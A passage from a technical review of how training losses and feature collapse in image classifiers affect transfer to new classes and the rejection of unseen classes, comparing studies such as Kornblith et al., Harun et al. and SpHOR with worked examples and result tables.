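| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | Easy | Easy |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | Impossible | Easy |
| (−0.50, −0.87, 1) | (−0.50, −0.87, −1) | 6 | Easy | Impossible |
| (−0.50, −0.87, 0) | (−0.50, −0.87, 0) | 6 | Impossible | Impossible |

If an encoder discards information about wings and hulls, a classifier trained on its features can't tell airplanes from boats. Rejection suffers only if the features of airplanes and boats also resemble those of trucks, a known class. Conversely, a linear classifier may separate airplanes from boats perfectly even when a rejection rule based on the maximum logit accepts both as trucks.

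### Features that lose the differences between new classes

Most of the older evidence that classifiers discard information concerns transfer. In *CrossTransformers*, Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) studied few-shot learning, in which a system gets only a handful of labelled pictures of each new class. A standard method of the time, trained on 712 ImageNet classes, reached about 50% accuracy on other ImageNet classes, while an equivalent classifier trained on those other classes reached about 84%. Doersch and colleagues attributed the gap to "supervision collapse", in which a network loses any information it doesn't need for its training classes.

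When the nearest neighbours of new-class pictures in feature space were searched for among pictures of both training and new classes, only 5% belonged to the same class as the picture. Many of the rest came from a single wrong training class. One picture of a screw was close to buckeyes (round brown nuts), and one of a bassoon was close to letter openers. This should hurt rejection too, since the screw would count as familiar under a score based on distance to the nearest training picture.

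*LAVA* (2022) used a similar test to distinguish two forms of supervision collapse. In class collapse, most of a picture's ten nearest neighbours come from one training class. In domain collapse, they come from a training class with a similar meaning but have the visual style of the training set. For example, the nearest neighbours of a dog sketch may be photographs of dogs. Class collapse is the greater danger for a detector, because users often want it to ignore style.

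As part of their remedy, Doersch and colleagues trained the network to recognise altered copies of individual pictures as well as classes. *Supervised Momentum Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (Majumder, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2021) combined both aims in a single loss. The method's few-shot accuracy was on average about 4% higher than that of ordinary supervised contrastive training, which can itself suffer from class collapse.

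#### Higher accuracy, worse transfer

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses and tested the frozen features on eight other datasets. Cosine softmax, which computes logits from the angles between features and weight vectors, reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.0% for ordinary cross-entropy. But a linear classifier trained on its features recognised car models with only 36.7% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for cross-entropy.

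They traced the loss to how tightly each loss packed the classes. With $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ for the average cosine distance between pictures of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ for the average over all pairs, they measured class separation as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}.$$

Cross-entropy gave a class separation ($R^2$) of 0.35, so two pictures of the same class were on average 65% as far apart as two pictures chosen at random. With cosine softmax, they were 36% as far apart. Across the nine losses, those that separated classes more tended to have lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93).

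Cosine softmax divides the cosines by a temperature before the softmax. Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 38.6% to 25.7%. Higher accuracy on the known classes therefore can't be the direct cause of the poor transfer. The features had become specialised in the ImageNet classes, and when Kornblith and colleagues trained a new last layer for those same classes, the tightly packed features did better than those of cross-entropy. Tighter packing helped slightly on only one transfer dataset, a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are ImageNet classes.

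The damage was confined to the last few layers. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained whole networks on the new datasets, average accuracy was 86.2% for cross-entropy and 85.1% for cosine softmax, and on cars the two were equal at 91.3%. They didn't test rejection, but they and Vaze and colleagues both tried label smoothing. Vaze and colleagues found that it raised AUROC for unseen classes on TinyImageNet, while Kornblith and colleagues found that on ImageNet it lowered transfer accuracy for cars from 60.3% to 54.8%. The datasets differ, so this only suggests that the same change in training can help rejection and harm transfer.

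#### New classes at growing distance

New classes that are more distant from the known ones are harder to separate from one another but generally easier to reject. In *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020) ranked more than 5,000 other ImageNet classes by their similarity in meaning to the closest of the usual thousand, and divided them into five levels of 1,000 classes. They then trained a linear classifier for each level on the frozen features of 31 networks. An ordinary ResNet50 reached 75.8% accuracy on the known classes and 67.9% on the nearest level, and every network's accuracy kept falling towards the most distant level. Lang and colleagues found that unseen bird and insect species were easier to reject the more distant they were from the known ones.

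Sariyildiz and colleagues retrained the whole ResNet50 on each level to check whether distant classes are harder to tell apart in any features. The frozen features fell further behind the retrained ones as distance grew, which supports their view that the frozen features were less informative for more distant classes. Networks trained without labels generalized better. DINO, for example, reached only 74.8% on the known classes but did better than the ordinary ResNet50 on all five levels.

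### Controlling collapse in one network

These transfer studies suggest that packing the known classes tightly harms transfer, but it might help a detector reject unseen classes. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured both transfer and rejection on the same networks. They trained the networks on ImageNet-100, which contains 100 ImageNet classes, and tested them on eight other datasets.

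They inserted a small module, called a projector, between the encoder and the last layer, and sought to strengthen neural collapse in the projector's features while weakening it in the encoder's. The projector has two layers whose weights form a simplex, the symmetric arrangement that neural collapse produces, and stay fixed throughout training. Its output is rescaled to length one. The fixed weights and the rescaling are meant to make the projector's features collapse early and strongly.

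In the encoder, an extra term in the loss works against collapse. For a batch of $N$ pictures with encoder features $\bar z_1, \dots, \bar z_N$, rescaled to length one, training minimises

$$L_{\text{CE}} - \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \ne n} \lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i \rVert,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The second term rewards the encoder for moving each picture away from its nearest neighbour. If all pictures of a class shrank to one point, the distances would approach zero and the loss would grow without limit. Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch, with a method that treats each picture separately.

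They measured collapse by

$$C = \frac{1}{K} \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes the scatter of pictures around their class centres, $\Sigma_B$ describes the scatter of the centres themselves, and the dagger marks a form of inverse that also works when the centres don't vary in every direction. A lower value means stronger collapse. For rejection they used the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits and behaves much like the maximum logit. The table gives averages over the eight datasets, with FPR95 as the rejection error.

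| Network | Layer | Collapse measure | Transfer error | Rejection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| VGG17, last layer also a fixed simplex | Projector | 0.09 | 84.4% | 69.5% |
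| VGG17, last layer also a fixed simplex | Encoder | 3.79 | 57.4% | 90.6% |

In every network, the collapsed projector rejected unseen pictures better than the less collapsed encoder but transferred worse. The gap in transfer was widest when the last layer was also a fixed simplex, but that version did worse at both tasks than the main VGG17, whose last layer was trainable.

A single network can therefore use different layers for the two tasks. The main version had a transfer error of 41.9% using its encoder, compared with 49.5% for an ordinary VGG17, and a rejection error of 65.1% using its projector, compared with 94.9%. Its error on the known classes was almost the same as VGG17's (12.6% compared with 12.2%).

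### Why tight classes can help a detector

Suppose the truck logit averages 6 for pictures of trucks and 3 for pictures of unseen classes, and is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 1.5. A threshold that accepts 95% of the truck pictures is about 3.5, and it also accepts 36% of the unseen-class pictures. If training reduces the standard deviation for trucks to 0.5 and the logits for unseen classes don't change, the threshold rises to about 5.2 and accepts only 7% of the unseen-class pictures.

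The same change can also hurt transfer. To make all trucks look alike, the encoder has to suppress differences between them, such as outline or window shape. A linear classifier might need those features to separate airplanes from boats.

The gain in rejection depends on the unseen pictures staying in place. If training also pulls them towards the trucks, and their average rises to 5 while their standard deviation shrinks to 0.5, the threshold of 5.2 again accepts 36% of them. Collapse then doesn't improve rejection but still destroys differences between new classes. The screw among the buckeyes is an unseen picture that did move towards a known class. The trade-off is therefore possible but not mathematically necessary.

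### Where the trade-off breaks down

Harun and colleagues found that, across the layers of VGG17, the collapse measure had a correlation of 0.77 with rejection error and −0.60 with transfer error. But collapse increases with depth, and later layers are also closer to the output that training optimises for the known classes, so comparing layers doesn't isolate the effect of collapse.

Comparing different projectors at the same place in the network is more informative, and the relation between the collapse measure and rejection error nearly disappears in that comparison. Across the ten VGG17 versions for which Harun and colleagues report projector results, the rank correlation between the two is only 0.07. Five of the ten versions are listed below.

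| Projector | Collapse measure | Rejection error |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer also a fixed simplex | 0.09 | 69.5% |
| No term against collapse in the encoder | 0.26 | 67.5% |
| One layer instead of two | 0.38 | 87.4% |
| Main version | 0.39 | 65.1% |
| Projector weights learned instead of fixed | 0.50 | 74.0% |

The last two rows fit the trade-off, since fixing the projector's weights strengthened collapse and improved rejection. But strong collapse is evidently not enough for good rejection, because the one-layer projector was as collapsed as the main version and rejected unseen pictures no better than its own encoder did (86.6%). Strong collapse is evidently not the only way to improve rejection either. For ViT-Tiny, the modified network's projector was less collapsed than the features of an ordinary ViT-Tiny (2.75 against 2.47) but still had a lower rejection error (83.2% against 90.2%).

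Transfer doesn't follow the collapse measure exactly either. When Harun and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with squared error, the VGG17 encoder was about as collapsed as before (2.27 against 2.18), but its transfer error rose from 41.9% to 59.6%. Kornblith and colleagues also found that, of their nine losses, squared error produced by far the least transferable features.

#### Differences between datasets

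The averages combine very different results. On photographs of flowers, the VGG17 projector had a rejection error of 42%, compared with 82% for the encoder. On aircraft, the errors were 99.0% and 99.7%, both worse than guessing. One possible reason is that ImageNet's class "wing", which shows airplane wings, is among the 100 training classes. Airplanes would then contain many familiar features, and the familiarity hypothesis predicts that rejection fails in such cases.

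Some of the supposedly unseen pictures belong to known classes. STL-10, one of the eight datasets, includes dogs, cats and trucks, and the training classes include 19 dog breeds, tabby cats and pickup trucks. Accepting an STL-10 dog is arguably correct, but it counts as an error in the test. The pet dataset also overlaps with the training classes, since both include boxers and Chihuahuas. NINCO is probably the cleanest of the eight, since its makers checked it for overlap with ImageNet. VGG17 still showed a clear trade-off on NINCO. Its projector had a rejection error of 68% and a transfer error of 65%, while its encoder had 85% and 24%.

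#### Dependence on the score

Harun and colleagues measured rejection only with the energy score, which hardly worked on ordinary networks. It accepted 94.9% of unseen pictures with VGG17 and 97.4% with ResNet18, while guessing would accept 95%. So the encoder's high rejection error doesn't show that its features lack the information needed to reject unseen classes. Using an oracle detector, Garrepalli found that ordinary features contain much more of this information than the usual scores use. Features that separate 64 NINCO classes from one another with an error of 24% might well separate those classes from the known ones too. Testing the encoder with an oracle detector, or at least with a distance score, would help settle this.

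Ray (2026) found in a small study, *Don't Collapse Your Features*, that tighter classes slightly worsened detection with a different score. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, which pulls the features of each picture towards the centre of its class. The detector combined a Mahalanobis distance with two other measures. CenterLoss improved accuracy on the known classes but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. This is weak evidence against the idea that tighter classes always help, because the difference is small and the part of the detector that combined the measures was trained on house numbers, which were also one of the three test sources.

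Researchers also disagree about what earlier work found. Haas and colleagues rescaled features to length one during training. Harun and colleagues cite that study as evidence that collapse improves rejection, while Yang and colleagues (2026) cite it as evidence that collapse harms rejection and that the rescaling partly repairs the harm. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) also argues that collapse is harmful, because the compression behind good classification makes detectors miss inputs with simple geometric structure.

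Studies may disagree about collapse partly because they use different scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compared many scores across networks and four training datasets, and found that their ranking changed with the degree of collapse. Scores that use class centres or the boundaries between classes did relatively better on strongly collapsed features, while scores based on gradients or the wider shape of the feature distribution did relatively better on less collapsed ones. Using only eight measurements of collapse, a model fitted only on VGG-13 networks could predict a shortlist of scores for ResNet-18 networks. The best score on that shortlist had, on average, 55 to 80% less excess error relative to the best available score than the strongest single score used for every network.

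## Other losses trained on the same known classes

Cross-entropy is one of several losses that can train an encoder on labelled pictures of cats, dogs and trucks. Others compare pictures directly with one another, enforce a gap between classes, or add a second task such as reconstructing the picture. Several of these have produced higher AUROCs than cross-entropy on unseen classes. A loss can do this by making the encoder keep more information about features such as wings, or by arranging the same information so that a simple score can use it. Some gains, however, appeared only because the new loss was compared with an undertrained cross-entropy network, like those Vaze and colleagues had criticised.

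### Supervised contrastive loss

Supervised contrastive training compares all the pictures in a batch, which usually includes randomly altered copies. For each picture in turn, called the anchor, the other pictures of its class are positives and the pictures of other classes are negatives. A small projection network turns the encoder's features into a vector $z_i$ of length one, so that the product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. After training, researchers discard the projection network and keep the encoder. With $P(i)$ for the positives of anchor $i$, its loss is

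$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \ne i} \exp(z_i^\top z_a/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose the anchor is a truck, and the batch contains one other truck and one cat. If the cosine is 0.8 for the other truck and 0.5 for the cat, a temperature of 0.5 gives

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{1.6}}{e^{1.6}+e^{1.0}} = 0.44.$$

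The next table repeats the calculation at a lower temperature and with the two similarities swapped.

| Cosine with the other truck | Cosine with the cat | Loss at $\tau = 0.5$ | Loss at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 3.05 |

At the low temperature, the loss is close to zero for an anchor whose neighbours are in the right order and large when they are in the wrong order. It also gives more weight to the most similar negatives. If the batch also contained a dog with a cosine of 0.2, the cat would push the anchor away 1.8 times as strongly as the dog at a temperature of 0.5, and 20 times as strongly at 0.1.

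### Class collapse

The supervised contrastive loss does not reward the encoder for distinguishing one truck from another. The loss keeps falling as the vectors for a pickup and a tanker move closer together, until they coincide. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 proof by Graf and colleagues that the loss is lowest when each class shrinks to a single point and the points are spread out symmetrically. Neural collapse produces the same arrangement, so supervised contrastive training can erase detail within classes just as cross-entropy can.

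Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, studied encoders that learn broad classes and then have to separate their subclasses. They proved that if the encoder collapses fully, mapping every picture in a class to the same point, the error on subclasses approaches its maximum as the amount of data grows. To counter this, they added a second loss with weight $\alpha$ and gave the supervised loss weight $1-\alpha$. The second loss pulls each picture towards an altered copy of itself and pushes it away from other pictures of its own class. For two classes, they proved that at some values of $\alpha$ above 2/3, a moderately spread arrangement has a lower loss than either complete collapse or complete scattering.

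But spread alone doesn't preserve subclasses. If a pickup and a tanker swap places within the truck class, the loss can stay the same, so the two kinds may end up mixed at random. Chen and colleagues show two spread-out arrangements whose transfer performance differs by 35.4 points. They used the altered copies and an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it, to keep similar pictures together. The complete method separated subclasses 11.1 points better than supervised contrastive training, averaged over five datasets.

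Lee and colleagues analysed a simpler mixture in which each picture is pulled towards its altered copy and pushed away from all other pictures, whatever their class. They recommended it because the second loss of Chen and colleagues, taken alone, can place pictures of different classes closer together than pictures of the same class. For $K$ equally large classes with many pictures each, the condition for avoiding collapse is approximately

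$$\alpha > \frac{K}{K-1+\exp\!\left(\frac{K}{(K-1)\tau}\right)}.$$

With ten classes, the self-supervised loss needs a weight of at least 0.80 at a temperature of 0.9, and at least 0.55 at 0.5. At the common temperature of 0.1, a very small weight is enough. The theorem treats the features as free variables in a space with almost as many dimensions as there are pictures, but Lee and colleagues found that it also predicted the spread of real features well in much smaller spaces.

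Adding a self-supervised loss to the supervised one improved transfer only modestly. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 with different weights on the two losses and tested its frozen encoder on 11 other datasets. The average accuracy was 68.0% with the supervised loss alone, 69.1% with equal weights and 63.1% with the self-supervised loss alone. The supervised loss alone had nearly collapsed the classes, with a within-class variance of 0.014 on a scale that ends at 1, yet its accuracy was only about one point below the best. They measured the variance after the projection network and the accuracy before it, so the encoder had probably kept detail that the projection removed.

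These experiments measured transfer, so they don't show that preventing collapse helps a detector.

### Better rejection with worse transfer

Xu, Shen and Zhao tested rejection and transfer on the same encoders in *Contrastive Open Set Recognition* (2023). They trained each encoder on half the classes of a dataset, froze it, and trained a small classifier on its features with cross-entropy. They used this classifier's maximum logit as the rejection score. To measure transfer, they trained another classifier on labelled pictures from the other half of the classes.

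Xu and colleagues also changed the contrastive loss to work with Mixup and label smoothing. The ordinary loss treats two pictures as belonging to either the same class or different classes, but a blend of a cat and a dog doesn't clearly fit either case when compared with a picture of a cat. They replaced this yes-or-no label with the cosine between the pictures' label vectors. An even blend has a similarity of 0.71 to both a pure cat and a pure dog, and the loss pulls it towards each with a corresponding weight. They intended the blends to stand in for unseen classes, although all of them are made from known-class pictures.

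| Dataset and training | Accuracy on known classes | Accuracy on unseen classes after retraining | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 77.2% | 62.6% | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive | 77.8% | 59.3% | 0.779 |
| CIFAR-100, contrastive with soft labels | 79.5% | 60.5% | 0.791 |
| TinyImageNet, cross-entropy | 63.7% | 49.1% | 0.681 |
| TinyImageNet, supervised contrastive | 63.8% | 41.3% | 0.716 |
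| TinyImageNet, contrastive with soft labels | 66.1% | 45.4% | 0.721 |

On TinyImageNet, the ordinary contrastive loss raised the AUROC by 0.035 while accuracy on the known classes hardly changed, so better classification can't explain the gain. The features also became less useful for separating the unseen classes from one another. Xu and colleagues explained both results with the familiarity hypothesis. In their view, contrastive training concentrates on the features that best distinguish the known classes. Unseen classes are less likely to have these features, so their logits are lower, but the same features are of little use for telling unseen classes apart.

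The contrastive loss seems to have made rejection easier without adding information about the unseen classes, though an oracle detector would test this more directly.

It's less clear whether the comparison was fair to the cross-entropy network. In their accuracy tests, Xu and colleagues trained plain networks with the same random changes to the images, but they acknowledged that contrastive training needs more epochs. Vaze and colleagues had found that longer training alone can raise a cross-entropy network's AUROC.

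In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues used the old cross-entropy figures of 0.677 on the CIFAR-10 split and 0.577 on TinyImageNet. Their contrastive method reached 0.942 and 0.809. Vaze and colleagues had already reached 0.936 and 0.830 with a well-trained ordinary classifier, so the contrastive method was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and behind on TinyImageNet. In further tests with unknown images from other datasets, Xu and colleagues searched for the rejection threshold that gave their own method the highest score, but took other methods' scores from earlier papers.

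### Joining features from different temperatures

Xu (2024) argued in *Know Yourself Better* that a detector works better if its encoder learns many features that characterise the known classes, since an unseen object is unlikely to match them all. For example, a classifier that can recognise trucks by their wheels alone may not learn to represent the cab or the cargo box, so it might mistake an airplane with visible wheels for a truck.

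Xu used the temperature to produce such variety. The derivative of the loss with respect to the similarity of a positive pair contains the factor $1/\tau$, so a low temperature can pull dissimilar images of the same class together much more strongly. Xu concluded that low temperatures make the encoder learn features that are otherwise hard to learn, while high temperatures are better for separating classes.

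This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' theory that low temperatures help prevent collapse, but Xu analysed the forces during training with the supervised loss alone. Lee and colleagues described the end state under a mixed loss, where a low temperature makes the self-supervised part more effective at keeping pictures of the same class apart.

Xu trained separate ResNet-18 networks at temperatures of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005, joined their feature vectors end to end, and used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class as the rejection score. The joined features did better than features from a single network on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Because two training runs never learn exactly the same features, Xu also joined features from networks trained at the same temperature as a control. These did worse than features joined across different temperatures, so the number of networks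 is unlikely to account for the whole benefit.

A version that needed less compute used one network, whose temperature moved smoothly up and down between 0.05 and 0.03 during training. The table compares both versions with earlier results on the standard splits.

| Method | Encoder | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues, cross-entropy with maximum logit | Small network | 0.936 | 0.830 |
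| Xu and colleagues, ordinary contrastive loss | Small network | 0.937 | 0.796 |
| Xu and colleagues, contrastive loss with soft labels | Small network | 0.942 | 0.809 |
| Xu, one network with changing temperature | ResNet-18 | 0.940 | 0.866 |
| Xu, features from three temperatures | Three ResNet-18s | 0.950 | 0.883 |

The improvement on TinyImageNet is large, but Xu's method differs from the baselines in network, loss and score all at once. Xu took at least some of the baseline figures from earlier papers and did not train a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy under the same conditions. The gain from the three networks should also be compared with the gain from combining several cross-entropy networks. Vaze and colleagues raised their AUROC from 0.830 to 0.840 by combining five of those, although they used a smaller network and may have combined the five differently.

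In Xu's experiments, a single network with a fixed temperature of 0.05 had an AUROC of 0.888 on CIFAR-10, well below a properly trained cross-entropy network. Varying the temperature on a cosine schedule raised the AUROC to 0.928, while stepwise, linear and exponential schedules gave 0.881 to 0.892. Xu chose the cosine schedule for its open-set results, so part of its advantage may come from picking the best of several attempts.

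Joining features produces a vector that contains all the information in each part. The controls support Xu's claim that different temperatures contribute different information. They don't show how much of that information concerns unseen classes, because a better estimate of the distance to known classes could also raise the AUROC.

### Triplets and other distance-based losses

The triplet loss uses an anchor $A$, a positive $P$ from the same class and a negative $N$ from another class. It demands that the negative be farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least a margin $m$:

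$$L = \max\{0,\; d(z_A,z_P) - d(z_A,z_N) + m\}.$$

Suppose another truck lies at a distance of 0.4 from the anchor, a cat lies at 0.6, and the margin is 0.3. The loss is 0.1, and it reaches zero once the cat moves out to 0.7. After that, this triplet no longer affects training. The triplet loss therefore doesn't require all trucks to share one point, unlike the supervised contrastive loss.

Garrepalli trained a ResNet34 with this loss on the six known CIFAR-10 classes, using the 3,000 most difficult triplets in each batch of 150 pictures. The AUROC of the local outlier factor rose from 0.443 with cross-entropy features to 0.660 with the new ones. The AUROC of an isolation forest, which scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest, rose from 0.593 to 0.679. Both were still below the 0.776 that the cross-entropy network achieved with the maximum logit.

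An oracle detector trained on the layer just before the triplet network's final output reached 0.917, within the margin of error of the 0.905 for cross-entropy features. The local outlier factor reached only 0.462 on that layer, hardly better than with cross-entropy. The information needed to detect unseen classes was already present there, and the network's last step arranged it so that distances became more useful, which helps explain the improvement.

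That step may also have removed some information. The AUROC of an oracle with one output for each known class and another for all unseen classes fell from 0.818 before the last step to 0.775 after it. Garrepalli found distance-based losses difficult to tune, so the result doesn't show that the triplet loss must do worse than cross-entropy.

A related loss did better on larger photographs. Meyer and Drummond (2019), in *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision*, compared each picture with stored training pictures near it in feature space. Write $c_j$ for the stored features of training picture $j$. The probability of class $k$ is

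$$p_k(x) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,y_j=k} \exp\!\left(-\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)},$$

where both sums cover only the nearest neighbours of $x$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. Training minimises minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which draws pictures of a class together and moves other classes away.

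Meyer and Drummond trained VGG16 networks on half the classes of three datasets and tested how well they rejected the other half. For the new loss, the table includes both the network's highest class probability and the distance to the nearest training picture.

| Loss and score | Cars | Flowers | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, highest probability | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.731 |
| Cross-entropy, best of the tested scores | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.740 |
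| Distance-based loss, highest probability | 0.890 | 0.904 | 0.784 |
| Distance-based loss, nearest training picture | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.796 |

Most of Meyer and Drummond's gain came with the new loss, before they switched to the distance score. On cars, the new loss improved detection using the highest probability by 0.057, and switching to the distance score added another 0.013. The features may therefore have improved, but the new loss also computes probabilities differently, which could explain the gain instead. Running an oracle detector on both networks could distinguish these explanations.

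The baselines date from 2019. Meyer and Drummond did not test the maximum logit, and they do not report trying to improve how the cross-entropy network was trained. Vaze and colleagues later did about as well or better on unseen birds with an ordinary classifier, though they used a ResNet-50 and a different split.

### Margins for faces that are new at test time

Distances between features are especially important in face recognition because most people a system is used on were not in its training set. The outputs of its last layer cannot identify these people, so the system instead compares the features of a new photograph with those of a stored one and accepts a match if the angle between them is small. For this to work, the features must be similar for photographs of the same person and different for photographs of different people, even if those people were not in the training set.

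Ordinary cross-entropy asks only that the correct class have the highest probability, which leaves room for wide variation within a class. The additive angular margin, the basis of a face-recognition method called ArcFace, makes the task harder during training. It rescales features and weight vectors to length one, computes the angle $\theta_k$ between the picture and each class, and adds a margin $m$ to the angle of the correct class:

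$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{k\ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_k}}.$$

The constant $s$ sets the scale of the logits. Suppose there are only two classes, truck and cat, $s$ is 10, and a truck picture's features lie 40 degrees from the truck direction and 60 degrees from the cat direction. Without a margin, the probability of truck is 0.93 and the loss is 0.07. Adding a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, raises the truck angle used in the loss to 69 degrees. The probability falls to 0.20 and the loss rises to 1.59, although the classifier already picks the right class. The features have to move much closer to the truck direction before the loss becomes small again.

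An angular-margin loss trains the encoder to ignore whatever varies between pictures of one class, such as lighting and pose in photographs of faces. Photographs of people outside the training set vary in the same ways, so this training can help with them too. It is less likely to help when the known classes are trucks and the unseen ones are airplanes. Kornblith and colleagues found that cosine softmax, which also uses angles but has no margin, produced features that transferred poorly from ImageNet to other kinds of objects.

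Recognising strangers is also a different task from rejecting unseen classes, where a margin helps only if airplanes don't land near the trucks.

### Perpendicular class directions

In *SpHOR*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025) proposed a loss designed for open-set recognition that uses angles without a margin. They argued that features shared by several known classes make related unseen classes look like known ones, so each known class should have its own independent direction in feature space.

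The method first trains the encoder and a projection network. Every projected picture $z_i$ and every class direction $\mu_k$ has length one, and the probability of a class depends on the cosine between them:

$$P_{ik} = \frac{\exp(z_i^\top\mu_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i^\top\mu_j/\tau)}.$$

The loss is cross-entropy between these probabilities and the label, which can be a blend. Mixup can therefore supply ambiguous pictures that the encoder learns to place between the class directions. A second term pushes the directions towards right angles:

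$$R = \log \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i\ne j} \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_i^\top\mu_j)^2}{\tau}\right).$$

Squaring makes the term penalise opposite directions as well as similar ones. Afterwards, Bahavan and colleagues discard the projection and the class directions, freeze the encoder, and train an ordinary classifier on its features. They don't rescale the features at this stage because their length can help identify unseen classes.

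In the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse, the cosine between class directions is −0.5 with three classes, which differs clearly from the 0 of perpendicular directions. With 100 classes it is −0.01, so the second term can do little more than speed up or strengthen a separation that the first term already favours.

#### Results and baselines

The main tests used the bird, car and aircraft datasets of the Semantic Shift Benchmark with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In each cell, the first AUROC is for unseen classes less similar to the known ones, and the second is for unseen classes more similar to them. All rows use the maximum logit, and both cross-entropy rows include label smoothing.

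| Training | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.832 / 0.740 | 0.840 / 0.766 | 0.852 / 0.737 |
| Cross-entropy with Mixup | 0.862 / 0.780 | 0.873 / 0.824 | 0.873 / 0.753 |
| Supervised contrastive | 0.885 / 0.754 | 0.909 / 0.793 | 0.830 / 0.799 |
| SpHOR without the second term | 0.911 / 0.836 | 0.946 / 0.833 | 0.906 / 0.823 |
| SpHOR | 0.917 / 0.833 | 0.941 / 0.831 | 0.915 / 0.811 |

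Bahavan and colleagues report improvements of up to 5.2% in AUROC on this benchmark. They took more care with the baseline than many earlier papers did, retraining it with Mixup, and they did not tune any method on the test images. But reusing old settings doesn't make the comparison equal. Vaze and colleagues had chosen the baseline's settings for pretrained weights that were no longer available, so the retrained baseline used those settings with different weights. Bahavan and colleagues' *Supplementary- SpHOR* lists a learning rate of 0.001 for the pretrained baseline and 0.1 for the new method.

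This probably weakened the baseline. On birds, Vaze and colleagues originally obtained 0.883 for the less similar classes and 0.793 for the more similar ones. On aircraft, they obtained 0.907 and 0.823. Compared with those figures, SpHOR is still 0.034 and 0.040 better on birds, but on aircraft it is only 0.008 better for the less similar classes and 0.012 worse for the more similar ones.

The results of training from random weights are another sign of unequal tuning. Cross-entropy with Mixup classified only 56.9% of known birds correctly, compared with 82.7% for SpHOR, and its AUROC for less similar birds was 0.702, compared with 0.875. The 26-point gap in accuracy suggests that the cross-entropy network had learned the known classes badly, so its low AUROC is weak evidence about the loss itself.

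Small batches also put the contrastive baseline at a disadvantage. Both it and SpHOR used batches of 64 images on these datasets. With 100 classes, a batch of that size contains on average fewer than one other image of the anchor's class, not counting altered copies. SpHOR compares images with class directions, so it doesn't need other images of the same class in the batch. On aircraft, reducing the batch from 64 to 16 lowered the contrastive network's area under the open-set classification rate curve from 0.724 to 0.629, but raised that of SpHOR without Mixup from 0.787 to 0.818.

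SpHOR's gains are smaller on the older benchmarks. It scored 0.945 on the CIFAR-10 split and 0.841 on TinyImageNet, each about 0.01 above the ordinary classifier of Vaze and colleagues. Bahavan and colleagues took the competing results from earlier papers.

#### Which parts of SpHOR help

The second term, which encourages perpendicular directions, is the most distinctive part of the method but contributed little. With pretraining, adding it slightly lowered the AUROC for unseen classes more similar to the known ones on all three datasets. Without pretraining, it raised that AUROC from 0.752 to 0.775 on birds but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.815 on aircraft. On TinyImageNet, the average angle between class centres increased from 74 to 83 degrees, but the AUROC rose only from 0.838 to 0.841.

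Mixup and label smoothing mattered more. Adding both raised SpHOR's average AUROC from 0.869 to 0.930 for less similar classes and from 0.794 to 0.832 for more similar ones. They can't explain its whole lead, because cross-entropy with the same two additions averaged 0.869 and 0.786. SpHOR's loss and training settings together seem to account for the rest.

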